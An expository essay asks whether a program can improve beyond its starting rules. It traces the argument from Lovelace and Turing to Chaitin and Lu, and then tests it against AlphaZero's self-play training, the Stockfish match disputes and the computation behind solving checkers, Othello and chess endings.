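# What superhuman game play learned from rules alone shows about the limits of self-improvement

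## The argument that a program cannot exceed its starting axioms

In computing, self-improvement means that a program gets better at something through its own work, without new instructions or knowledge from people. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguished ordinary self-improvement, in which a program tunes itself to a task, from recursive self-improvement, in which it also improves its ability to improve. According to an old objection, both kinds are limited from the start, because everything a program produces follows from its fixed starting material and so never goes beyond what it already had.

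In 2017 the London company DeepMind produced an unusually clean test of this objection. Its program AlphaZero was given the rules of chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) but no human games, and it became stronger than any person at all three. Whether this refutes the objection depends on which of several different versions is meant.

Set out in premises, it runs like this:

1. A program begins with a fixed stock of material: its code, its rules and whatever data people supply.
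2. Without outside input it can reach only the *deductive closure* of that stock, which is everything that follows logically from it, whether or not anyone has worked it out.
3. A consequence of the stock adds nothing important to the stock.
4. Therefore a program working alone cannot improve in any important way.

*Axiom-ceiling argument* is a descriptive label for this argument, not a standard term. Axioms are the statements from which a chain of reasoning starts, and here the term covers everything the program starts with. Most writers have argued for premise 2 and left premise 3 unstated, although the argument depends mostly on premise 3.

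### From Lovelace to computability theory

Ada Lovelace gave the best-known early version of this argument in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. The engine, she wrote, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and has "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths". But she also pointed out that an engine can solve a formula nobody has ever worked out, as long as somebody knows the series of operations. She thought the value of this might be almost incalculable, because some useful quantities take too much time, labour and money to compute in practice. Her example was the motion of the Moon, for which astronomers had published several calculations of about 295 coefficients. Of these, 14 differed in sign from one calculation to another, and only 101 of the rest agreed exactly.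 She blamed errors in calculation more than errors in observation. On her account, then, astronomers still lacked the right values even though those values mostly followed from what they already knew.

The same thought came up in a 1960 exchange in the journal *Science*. The mathematician Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* rejected the popular view that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His evidence was checkers programs that learn. Such a program scores a position by adding up weighted features, such as the number of pieces and their mobility. From time to time it stops playing and works out which weights would have fitted the won games better than the lost ones. After 10 to 20 hours of this, Wiener reported, it could clearly outplay its programmer. He granted that the list of features was rigid, but he saw originality in the tactics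 and even in the weights.

IBM's Arthur Samuel disagreed with Wiener, even though he had described the first strong program of this sort a year earlier in *Some Studies In Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). He replied in September 1960 that a machine is not a genie and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions the machine seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that the machine derives from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer specified.

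Samuel was arguing about will, denying that learning machines had purposes of their own after Wiener warned that they might slip out of human control. On skill, his own program counts against premise 3. He supplied the features, the search and the rule for adjusting the weights. The good weights followed from these and the record of play, but Samuel did not know them until the machine had computed them. In the early 1960s the program beat the Connecticut state champion, according to IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel*. That was a single game, and the program had also drawn on moves that checkers experts thought good, so the case does not show what a program can learn from the rules alone.

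A few years later, Burck (1964) gave readers of *Fortune* a popular form of the argument in *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, which described a computer's conclusions as "the logical consequences of the data and program fed into it". The description is fair enough, but it is an objection only if logical consequences are easy to derive.

In *Gödel's Theorem and Information* (1982), the IBM mathematician Gregory Chaitin tried to quantify premise 2. He wanted to be able to say that nobody can derive a twenty-pound theorem from ten pounds of axioms. He defined an object's weight as the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The weight of a set of axioms is roughly the length of a program that lists all their theorems. His result, which is related to Gödel's theorem on unprovable truths, is that axioms weighing N bits cannot prove that any particular object weighs much more than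 N bits, even though all but finitely many objects do. A separate version of the argument uses Claude Shannon's measure of information, which computation alone cannot increase.

The argument is by contradiction. Suppose the axioms did yield such a proof. Then a short program could run through all the proofs in order, stop at the first one of this kind and print the object it is about. This program needs only the N bits of the axioms plus a small fixed overhead, so it would compute the object from fewer bits than the proven minimum.

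The pounds metaphor is less precise than the theorem. Ordinary arithmetic proves that n = n for every whole number n, including numbers whose shortest description is far longer than the axioms of arithmetic. A theorem can therefore contain such a number, but the axioms cannot prove how long its shortest description is.

Chaitin also supplied what may be the best counterexample to premise 3. Some programs eventually halt and others run for ever. The number of halting programs shorter than N bits can itself be written in N bits. Anyone who had this number could determine which of those programs halt by running them all side by side until that many had stopped. The rest would never halt. The number is about as compact as an axiom can be, and an enormous body of mathematics follows from it, but Chaitin called it useless because the deductions take far too long. He made a similar remark about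 listing a system's theorems by checking every possible proof in turn, which works but takes "astronomical amounts of time".

The most recent version of the argument concerns computation in general. Chien-Ping Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, models an agent that can consult a source of outside answers and may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that does the rewriting. Lu proves that however the agent revises itself, any yes-or-no problem it becomes able to decide could already be decided by some program with access to the same outside answers and no limit on time or memory. Each revision is itself a computation, so one fixed program with that access can simulate the agent's entire history and return whatever the final version returns.

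Lu explicitly states that these results hold "without imposing a ceiling on practical improvement". C(A) ignores the computing resources a program needs, so a program that takes a second and one that takes longer than the age of the universe count as the same if they decide the same problem. The theorem also does not imply that a given agent will ever find the useful programs in the class. Lu gives the example of an agent that has a slow but reliable method for some problem and keeps storing answers in a table. The range of questions it answers quickly grows without end, though the agent never leaves C(A).

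Lu also ran a small experiment in which a learner had to identify a hidden yes-or-no rule by asking a teacher 12 questions. Some kinds of input came up more often than others. The learner's score was the chance that it could already determine the answer for an input drawn at random from this mix, averaged over the stages before the last reply. When the mix changed, a learner with a fixed method for choosing questions averaged 9 percent, while one that revised its own method averaged 50 percent without leaving C(A). A simple greedy method reached 53 percent with much less computation, so the experiment doesn't show that self-revision is better than simpler methods, but it does show a large improvement inside a fixed class.

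Yampolskiy's survey gives a starker example of the same gap. One proposed method of self-improvement is to check every possible string of source code up to some length and keep one that provably improves on the current program. This would find such a string if one exists, but no computer could complete the search. Yampolskiy noted that critics attribute the field's lack of success to a "bootstrap fallacy", but he left open whether any system can deliberately design one more complex than itself.

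### Turing's reply, and three claims to keep apart

Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, had answered premise 3 a decade before Samuel and Wiener argued about it. He treated Lovelace's remark as one of nine objections to thinking machines. In one variant, a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked who could be certain that his own original work was not the growth of a seed that teaching had planted, or the effect of following well-known general principles. If following from earlier material rules out originality, it threatens to rule it out for mathematicians too. (Samuel saw where this leads and drew the line at the human will, which he would not treat as an illusion.)

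Another variant of the objection is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had not calculated enough to know what to expect. He attributed the objection to a fallacy "to which philosophers and mathematicians are particularly subject", the assumption that a mind that learns a fact immediately knows all its consequences. He allowed that this assumption is often useful, but said that it is false and that people who forget this come to think there is "no virtue in the mere working out of consequences".

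Surprise is a poor measure of that virtue. Turing expected critics to reply that the creative act lies in the person who is surprised, and his own examples included surprises that came from careless calculation. Playing strength is a better measure because the result of a game doesn't depend on how anyone felt about it. But the axiom-ceiling argument combines three claims, which have to be separated to see what a game could show.

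One is *containment*, the claim that a program without outside input cannot derive anything outside the deductive closure of its starting material. This is premise 2, and it is true nearly by definition. Lu's theorem is a careful proof of one form of it. Nothing a program achieves could refute it, because any brilliant move the program found on its own would follow from what it started with.

Another is *closeness*, the idea that what lies inside the closure is close to what the program already has. Premise 3 depends on this. The claim has content only if closeness can be measured, and the natural measure is the amount of computation needed to find a particular consequence starting from the rules. Lovelace's lunar coefficients and Chaitin's useless axiom are both cases where that amount is very large.

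The last is *coverage*, which means that the facts that matter for the task lie inside the closure. The argument can be made with or without it. Someone who gives up closeness can still defend the conclusion by denying coverage, on the ground that the important facts are out in the world and cannot be deduced. Lu gives a minimal example in which a person privately picks 0 or 1, and nothing available to the program depends on the choice. No amount of reasoning will let the program name the number with certainty, but one truthful message from the person will.

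A game such as chess can test only closeness. Containment holds there as it does everywhere, and coverage holds because chess is a closed world, meaning that every fact that matters follows from rules the program already has. Suppose a program given only the rules and a general learning method climbs from random to superhuman play. It had no new facts to learn from, so it must have improved by working out consequences of the rules, and those consequences cannot have been close. Failure would be less informative, since the program might have stayed weak because there was little to find or because it searched badly.

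A defender might answer that progress inside a game is not "important" improvement, since the rules already determined everything in it. But if "important" just means "outside the closure", the conclusion repeats premise 2 and no longer gives a reason to expect programs to be weak.

### Rules as axioms in tic-tac-toe

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to show in full how rules act as axioms. X and O take turns marking empty squares on a three-by-three board, starting with X. The first player to mark three in a line wins, and a full board without a line is a draw. The empty board corresponds to an axiom, each legal move to a step of inference, and each reachable position to a theorem. The *game tree* starts at the empty board and has a branch for each legal move at every turn until the game ends. It contains 255,168 complete games, which pass through 5,478 different positions.

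The rules assign a result only to finished games: +1 if X has won, −1 if O has won, 0 for a draw. Values for all other positions come from working backwards, a method that goes by the name of *backward induction*:

- if it is X's turn, the value of the position is the highest value among the positions X can move to;
- if it is O's turn, the value is the lowest value among the positions O can move to.

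Take a position near the end, with X to move:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| X | X | O |
| empty | O | X |
| empty | empty | O |

O threatens to complete the diagonal from top right to bottom left. X has three moves, and after each of them O has two replies:

| X plays | Results of O's two replies | Value, with O choosing |
|---|---|---|
| bottom left | middle left: draw (0); bottom middle: X wins (+1) | 0 |
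| middle left | bottom left: O wins (−1); bottom middle: X wins (+1) | −1 |
| bottom middle | bottom left: O wins (−1); middle left: draw (0) | −1 |

X picks the highest of 0, −1 and −1, so the position has the value 0. Only one move guarantees X a draw, and X cannot win against a careful opponent.

The same procedure can be carried back to the empty board. Because of symmetry, X has only three different openings. If X takes a corner, O draws by taking the centre and loses with any of the other seven replies. If X takes the centre, O's four corner replies draw and the four edge replies lose. If X takes an edge, four replies draw and four lose. O always has a drawing reply, so every opening has the value 0, and so does the empty board. The empty board's value is the *game value*, the result when both sides play perfectly. The backed-up tree is a proof of this value, which makes tic-tac-toe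 a *solved game*.

A beginner who has just learned the rules of tic-tac-toe has all the information logically needed to play perfectly, but may well answer a centre opening with an edge move and lose. A computer can work out perfect play from the rules in a fraction of a second, and many children can do it in a few afternoons. The game is therefore useful for showing what the closure of a set of rules (everything that follows logically from them) contains, but it is much too small to be a serious test of how hard those consequences are to find.

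The reasoning does not depend on the size of the board. In a finite game where two players take turns, there is no luck and both see the whole position (a *perfect-information game*), every final position has a result. A position's value can be worked out once every position that can follow it has a value, so working backward from the end eventually gives the starting position a value. Either one player can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. The result is named after Ernst Zermelo, who published on chess in 1913. Schwalbe and Walker, in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, found that most modern statements of the theorem match only part of what he did, and that Dénes Kőnig and László Kalmár later generalised his approach considerably. Chess therefore has a value fixed by its rules, just as tic-tac-toe does, although nobody has computed it.

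## How AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned from the rules

Chess and Go have far too many positions for backward induction, so a program that plays them has to estimate the values it cannot compute. DeepMind's first program to learn such estimates without human games was AlphaGo Zero, which appeared in October 2017, two months before AlphaZero. It played only Go, in which two players place black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and compete for territory. In March 2016, an earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo, had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by 4 games to 1. AlphaGo had begun by imitating the moves of human experts, whereas AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and improved through *self-play*, playing all its training games against itself.

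### The training loop

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, built the program around a single neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights. For any position the network returns a probability for each move (the *policy*) and a number between −1 and +1 that predicts the result for the player whose turn it is (the *value*). Training goes like this:

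1. Give the network random weights. Its probabilities and predictions mean nothing yet.
2. From the current position, run a search that uses the network to decide which continuations to examine. The search produces its own, revised probabilities for the moves.
3. Play a move according to the revised probabilities, then do the same for the other side, and so on until the game ends.
4. Score the final position by the rules: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss.
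5. Store every position of the game together with the search's probabilities and the result.
6. Adjust the weights so that the network's policy moves towards the search's probabilities and its value moves towards the result.
7. Go back to step 2 with the adjusted network.

Nobody intervenes after step 1. The rules are the only source of information about the game. They determine which moves are legal, what position each move leads to and who has won.

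As a further safeguard, AlphaGo Zero used a newly adjusted network to generate games only if that network won more than 55 percent of a 400-game match against the best network so far. AlphaZero dropped this test and always played with its latest weights.

The search in step 2 is a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores continuations selectively and spends most effort on moves that look promising. It consists of many short simulations, 1,600 per move in AlphaGo Zero's training and 800 in AlphaZero's. Each simulation starts from the current position and walks down the tree of positions that the search has examined so far. At every position s on the way it takes the move a with the highest value of

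Q(s, a) + c_puct × P(s, a) × √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

The symbols have these meanings:

- N(s, a) is the number of earlier simulations that took move a from position s, and Σ_b N(s, b) is the total over all moves b from that position.
- Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions those simulations reached, seen from the side of the player choosing the move.
- P(s, a) is the probability that the network's policy gave to the move beforehand.
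- c_puct is a constant that sets how much weight the search gives to exploring.

Q is higher for moves that have done well in earlier simulations. The rest of the formula is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried, and a move's bonus shrinks as the search visits it more. When a simulation reaches a position that isn't in the tree, the network evaluates it and the search adds it to the tree. The search then adds one visit to every move on the path and updates each move's average.

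### One search update in numbers

A GitHub user, erenon (2018), in *Pseudo code of Alpha Zero*, posted a copy of AlphaZero's pseudocode in which c_puct is about 1.25 for small searches. The example below uses that figure and the same file's scale for values, where 0 is a loss, 0.5 a draw and 1 a win. Suppose a position has three legal moves and the search has run 16 simulations, so the square root is 4:

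| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Q + bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.30 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

B's bonus, for example, is 1.25 × 0.30 × 4 / 6 = 0.25. B has the highest sum, so the seventeenth simulation takes B, although the network gave A the highest probability. Suppose this simulation reaches a new position that the network rates at 0.85 for the player choosing between A, B and C. B now has 6 visits, and its average rises to (5 × 0.55 + 0.85) / 6 = 0.60. Its sum becomes 0.82 against 0.78 for A, so the next simulation takes B again. If the network had rated the new position at 0.25 instead, B's average would have dropped to 0.50 and its sum to 0.72, and the next simulation would have gone back to A.

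After 800 simulations the visits might be 200 for A, 560 for B and 40 for C. Dividing by 800 gives search probabilities of 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The network is then trained to predict these instead of its original 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Visit counts are steadier than the averages, since a move with one lucky evaluation can have a high average but will not have many visits.

Step 6 adjusts the weights to reduce a single number, the *loss*:

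l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result and v the value the network predicted, both on a scale from −1 to +1. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is 0.8² = 0.64. In the middle term, π(a) is the search's probability for move a and p(a) is the network's. With the figures above, this term is 1.09, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.75 if the network's probabilities matched the search's. The last term is the sum of the squares of all the weights θ, multiplied by a small constant c (0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero). It discourages very large weights, which tend to go with memorising the training positions.

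### Why the search can teach the network

Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program "becomes its own teacher". This sounds circular, because the search depends on the network it is supposed to teach.

The search avoids this circularity by using the rules, which the network's first guess doesn't do. It judges a move by positions that can follow from it, sometimes many moves later. If a simulation reaches the end of a game, the true result replaces the network's estimate.

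At the start of training, only the ends of games provide reliable information. A search that starts two moves before checkmate can find the mate even with a random network, because some simulations will reach it. The results of whole games also provide a weak signal, since a player with a large advantage wins more often than not even when both sides move at random. The network learns from these cases to recognise positions that are nearly won. A search that starts a few moves earlier then gets sensible values for the positions where it stops, so it can find moves that lead to nearly won positions, and the network learns from those moves too. Knowledge can therefore spread from the end of the game towards the opening. This process is loosely like the backward induction that solves tic-tac-toe, except that it uses estimates instead of exact values and covers only a tiny sample of positions.

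The search never has to be much better than the network it trains. Silver and Hassabis described a small improvement in each round, after which the improved network makes the next search stronger. This alternation between evaluating a way of playing and improving it is called *policy iteration*. Exact policy iteration comes with guarantees, but in Go it is only approximate, and Silver and colleagues wrote that the search "usually" selects much stronger moves than the network alone.

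The training loop can go wrong in at least two ways. First, the network's evaluations contain errors, which partly cancel when the search averages many of them, but an error shared by a whole family of positions does not cancel. Second, if the network gives a good move almost no probability, the search rarely explores it, and the network is then trained to keep its probability low. To counter this, a quarter of the prior probability at the start of each training search comes from random noise, so that any legal move may be tried.

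### What AlphaGo Zero achieved

The first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games, with about 0.4 seconds of thinking time per move. The developers tracked progress by *Elo rating*, a scale of playing strength on which a player with a lead of d points has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). This is about 76 percent for a 200-point lead and 91 percent for a 400-point lead. After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it played AlphaGo Lee under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match, with two hours of thinking time each, and won 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Zero ran on a single machine with four of Google's specialised chips for neural networks (*tensor processing units*, or TPUs), while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

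Beating an older program 100 times does not by itself show that human data would not have helped. Two other comparisons address that question more directly. In one, the team trained an identical network on a large collection of human games. This network was stronger at first, and it predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-play network, getting 54 percent right against 49 percent. Within 24 hours, however, the self-play program could beat it, so predicting professionals' moves more accurately did not mean playing better.

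The other comparison involved AlphaGo Master, which used the same kind of network and the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and received hand-designed features of the position. In January 2017 it had won 60 online games out of 60 against top professionals. A second AlphaGo Zero, with a larger network and 40 days of training on 29 million games, beat it 89 to 11. Their ratings of 5,185 and 4,858 would predict about 87 wins in 100. (The team tied the scale to the matches against human players, because ratings that come only from games between related programs run unrealistically high.)

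AlphaGo Zero learned Go in partly the same order as people do. After three hours of training it captured stones greedily, like a human beginner, and after 19 hours it showed a grasp of influence and territory. It rediscovered standard corner sequences and later preferred variations that professionals had not known. But it was surprisingly slow to understand ladders, which people learn in their first lessons. A ladder is a zigzag capturing sequence that can run across the whole board, and a person who sees that the pattern repeats can skip to the end. So how hard it is to discover a consequence of the rules depends on the method of reasoning as well as on the rules.

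### AlphaZero and the argument over Stockfish

AlphaZero applied nearly the same algorithm to chess, shogi and Go, with a separately trained network for each game. Since chess and shogi can end in draws, the network's value output estimates the expected result instead of the chance of winning. AlphaZero played against Stockfish (the 2016 computer chess champion), Elmo (the 2017 computer shogi champion) and the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

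DeepMind reported the results twice. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, released a preprint in December 2017. A year later Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published the full evaluation in the journal *Science*. People often mix up figures from the two:

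| | Preprint, December 2017 | *Science*, December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps per game | 700,000, of 4,096 positions each | the same |
| Chips playing the training games | 5,000 first-generation TPUs | the same |
| Chips adjusting the network | 64 second-generation TPUs | 16 second-generation TPUs |
| Length of training | chess 9 hours, shogi 12 hours, Go 34 hours | chess 9 hours, shogi 12 hours, Go 13 days |
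| Time to pass Stockfish | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Time to pass Elmo | under 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Time to pass AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours | 30 hours |
| Thinking time in matches | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| Chess, against Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi, against Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | won 91.2 percent |
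| Go, against AlphaGo Zero | 60 wins, 40 losses | won 61 percent |

AlphaZero took four hours to pass Stockfish because DeepMind trained it on a large computing cluster. Playing the training games on one of the cluster's chips would have taken more than two years.

Chess programmers objected mainly to the first match against Stockfish. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, told Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, that the fixed minute per move disabled Stockfish's code for deciding when a position deserves extra time. He added that the version was a year old and ran on far more parallel threads than anyone had properly tested, and that its hash table, which stores positions it has already analysed, was much too small. A poster in the forum thread *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong* estimated that Stockfish, at 70 million positions a second, would overwrite the whole one-gigabyte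 table about once every second. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura also complained about hardware, but he mistakenly thought AlphaZero was playing on a Google supercomputer. It used thousands of chips for training and four in the match.

The 2018 matches addressed most of these objections. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Stockfish now had the settings from its championship final, with 44 threads on 44 cores, a 32-gigabyte hash table and a database of solved endgames, and it managed its own time. AlphaZero also won matches against a newer development version, against a variant with a strong library of openings, and from opening positions used in a computer championship. McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, pointed out that AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time and lost only when it had a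 thirtieth.

Romstad's criticism still had merit. Between the first match and the main match of 2018, the share of draws rose from 72 to 84 percent, and AlphaZero's lead fell from about 100 Elo points to about 52. A perfectly even contest is impossible because Stockfish cannot use TPUs and AlphaZero plays poorly without such hardware.

The exact margin hardly matters for the axiom-ceiling argument, because Stockfish was already far beyond human players. When Doggers asked top grandmasters about the first match, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave said he "wouldn't even dream of winning one game against Stockfish". Even drawing against a weakened Stockfish would have shown superhuman play. The result has also been repeated inside and outside DeepMind. The *Science* paper reports similar performance from independent training runs, and volunteers reproduced the method in Leela Zero for Go and Leela Chess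 Zero for chess, as Haque (2021) describes in *Road to Perfection*.

### What the programs received besides the rules

"Rules alone" is a simplification. In the preprint, Silver and colleagues listed what AlphaZero had in the way of knowledge about its games. The rules come first, and they do more than sit in memory, since the search uses them as a *simulator*, a program that returns the exact result of any action. The other items are these:

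- *Board-shaped inputs.* The network receives each position as a stack of grids with the shape of the board. In chess there are 119 grids of 8 by 8. They show where each type of piece stood in the last eight positions, and they also record facts such as castling rights and repetitions. The network is *convolutional*, which means that it applies the same small pattern detectors everywhere on the board.
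- *Move encoding.* A chess move is a starting square plus one of 73 ways of moving, which gives 4,672 combinations. Shogi has 11,259. The program sets illegal moves to zero.
- *Scaled exploration noise.* The more legal moves a game typically offers, the more the noise concentrates on a few of them. The setting is 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go.
- *Caps on game length.* In training, a chess or shogi game that goes on too long counts as a draw, and an overlong Go game gets scored as it stands. The pseudocode sets the caps at 512 and 722 moves.

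AlphaGo Zero had two further aids. Rotating or reflecting a Go board does not change the game, so the program trained on all eight versions of every position and evaluated a randomly chosen version during search. Its developers also tuned the search settings automatically, choosing the ones that made a preliminary network play best, and tuned them again for the 40-day run. AlphaZero did not use the symmetry. It used AlphaGo Zero's settings for all three games, except for the noise and the schedule that controls how fast the weights change.

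### Is this built-in structure a kind of knowledge?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought the list of what was built into AlphaGo Zero was far too short. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he objected to DeepMind's statement that the program had started *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate. He treated cognition as a function of innate algorithms, innate formats for representing information, innate knowledge, and experience. In this framework, a blank slate would have no innate formats or knowledge and only a minimal algorithm.

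AlphaGo Zero fails this standard in several ways. Its programmers built in the tree search, the convolutional layers, the use of symmetry, the board and the rules. To use symmetry, they had to know that rotating the board is harmless in Go, though not in chess. Most of the paper's seventeen authors knew Go well, and one had been European champion.

Marcus compared these programs with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which received only the pixels, the score and the possible joystick actions, and had no search. He assumed that the Atari system could not have mastered Go, and inferred that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to the structure that the Atari system lacked. He suspected that DeepMind had tried the Atari system on Go and not reported the failure, but he offered no evidence.

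He is right that the program did not start from a blank slate, and the phrase "without human knowledge" in the AlphaGo Zero paper's title is an overstatement. The axiom-ceiling argument depends on whether the built-in structure already contained knowledge of good play or only made good play easier to find. If it contained such knowledge, people had supplied part of the answer, and the program's improvement would be less impressive. If it only made the search easier, the program still had to get the answer from the rules.

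At the time of the matches, Stockfish's built-in knowledge of good play included piece values and scores for pawn structure and king safety, all of which people had devised and tuned. Earlier Go programs ruled out moves that fill in a player's own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. AlphaGo Zero had no such rule and had to discover that these moves are usually terrible. AlphaZero started with no information that a queen is worth more than a pawn or that one legal move is better than another.

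Some of the items have also been roughly tested. When the team replaced the structured move encoding for chess and shogi with a plain list of moves, the final strength was almost the same and training was slightly slower. AlphaZero did not use Go's symmetry and still beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero, though it also trained for longer and on more games. In both cases the aid seems to have saved computation. The convolutional design suits Go well but chess rather badly, because a queen can cross the whole board in one move and pawns behave differently on different ranks, yet it worked for both games.

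Other evidence supports Marcus. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues compared four network designs, all trained on the same self-play games. Switching to a newer type of network from image recognition added over 600 Elo points, and merging the separate policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. Neither change contained any information about Go, so structure can greatly improve play without being knowledge of the game. A poor choice of structure might have left the program mediocre for any realistic amount of training. No experiment in these papers removed convolution or the search during training, so how much the program owes to either remains open. DeepMind's later program MuZero showed that a supplied simulator is not essential.

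AlphaGo Zero played at random in its first hour, even though every built-in element was already present. This is the best reason to think that the structure held no knowledge of good play. Over the following days only the weights changed, and only in response to games scored under the rules. Marcus himself remarked that the system would probably need retraining from scratch to play for a loss instead of a win. He meant this as a criticism of its flexibility, but it also suggests that the built-in part does not determine what counts as good play. If the sign of the result in step 4 were reversed, the same search and the same network should learn to lose, though this is a thought experiment and the papers do not report it.

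The program's games also suggest that it didn't rely on human advice. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) quotes the shogi champion Yoshiharu Habu as saying that some of its moves, such as bringing the king to the centre of the board, go against shogi theory. Its programmers are very unlikely to have built in advice that contradicts what experts believed.

Decades of research went into AlphaZero's method. People had learned by trial and error that looking ahead through a tree of moves works well in board games, and they built this search into AlphaZero. Marcus accepted that the same built-in structure may well be enough for other two-player games with full information, no element of chance and one side's gain equal to the other's loss. He saw no reason to expect it to work elsewhere, and thought that poker, Diplomacy and language would each need different built-in structure.

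## The cost of computing a game's consequences in checkers, Othello and Go

AlphaZero became far stronger than any person at chess, shogi and Go without establishing the value of the starting position, which is the result when both sides play perfectly. Establishing that value is much harder. People have done it for a few games and published how much computation they used. These figures measure *search cost*, the computation needed to find a particular consequence of the rules.

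### What it took to solve checkers and Othello

In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The game has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. The team started in 1989 and at its peak in 1992 ran more than 200 processors at once. The work stopped in 1996 because the problem was still too hard. It resumed in 2001 on faster machines, and a database that had taken seven years to compute now took a month.

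The proof worked from both ends of the game. The team applied backward induction to all positions with one piece, then two, and so on up to ten, which gave exact values for 39 trillion positions. It also searched forward from the start of the game until the lines of play reached this database. Checkers players must capture whenever they can, so the board empties quickly and most lines reach the database fairly soon. The team estimated that the forward search covered roughly 10^14 positions. Together, the two parts covered fewer than one in three million of the game's positions.

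The proof could leave out the rest because proving a draw requires only two strategies, one for each side, that never lose. A strategy for White has to answer every move Black might make, but it needs only one adequate move of its own in each position. In tic-tac-toe, once O has a corner reply that draws against a centre opening, the proof can ignore O's other seven replies. If each position offers b moves and a game lasts d turns, the full tree has about b^d final positions, but the proof needs only about b^(d/2) of them. *Alpha-beta search*, the standard method in chess and checkers programs, skips the irrelevant branches. It gets the full saving only if it tries the best moves first, so good guesses about moves reduce the computation needed for an exact proof.

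Even with the full saving, alpha-beta search alone would not have solved checkers. On optimistic assumptions, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that it would have to visit about 10^21 positions, which would have taken more than a lifetime. The database helped by cutting off the end of every line. The team also used Chinook, its own checkers program, which was already stronger than any person, to plan the proof. The team first treated every position that Chinook scored beyond some threshold as won or lost, completed an outline of the proof on that assumption, and then raised the threshold step by step until only proved results remained. When the team later pruned the 15.1 million searches it had ordered, it found that 3.3 million would have sufficed, though nobody could have known beforehand which ones.

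Othello, in which players place discs and flip the opposing discs they trap in a line, has about 10^28 positions. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved that it is also a draw. An existing Othello program, Edax, first estimated the result of each of the 2,958,551 positions that can arise with 50 squares still empty (counting mirror images once), spending ten seconds on each. Takizawa then selected 2,587 of these whose predicted results, if all correct, would prove that the starting position is a draw. To check these predictions, Edax solved 1.5 billion later positions exactly, which required searching 1.5 × 10^18 positions, or about one for every seven billion in the game. All 2,587 predictions were correct. The work was done on a company supercomputer, and at the search speed Takizawa reported, it would take a single 3-gigahertz processor core roughly 1,300 years.

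Expert players had predicted long before the proofs that checkers and Othello are draws with perfect play, and proving these results took far more work than guessing them. Much of the Othello computation went into positions where estimates already gave one side a clear advantage. A player can usually dismiss such positions, but a proof has to refute the bad moves too. This is one reason superhuman play can take so much less computation than solving the game.

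Checkers and Othello are only *weakly solved*. A program can now always get at least a draw from the starting position, but it may fail to take advantage of an opponent's mistake. Takizawa proposed the term "semi-strong" for a solution that always finds the best move, and *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) describes one for Othello on a smaller, 6-by-6 board.

### Chess endings and larger boards

Chess has between 10^40 and 10^50 positions, and exact results exist mainly for its endings. *Tablebases* store the value of every position with a small number of pieces. Programs compute them by working backwards from checkmate, and they cover all endings with up to seven pieces, kings included. Chess has about 4.2 × 10^14 legal positions with seven pieces and 3.8 × 10^16 with eight, so adding the eighth piece multiplies the work by about 90.

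In February 2026 the free chess site Lichess put part of the eight-piece endgame tables online. Lichess' *Op1* describes 63 tebibytes of data covering endings in which a white and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote unless something is captured first, so the computation does not need the results of most other eight-piece endings. These positions make up 1.3 percent of legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that occur in actual games. Lichess says the complete set is "not on the horizon".

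One position in the new tables comes from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov. On move 66, Black's only drawing move was bishop to the corner square h1. Analysts took about thirty years to establish this convincingly, although it follows from the rules of chess, and anyone can now look it up instantly in the tables.

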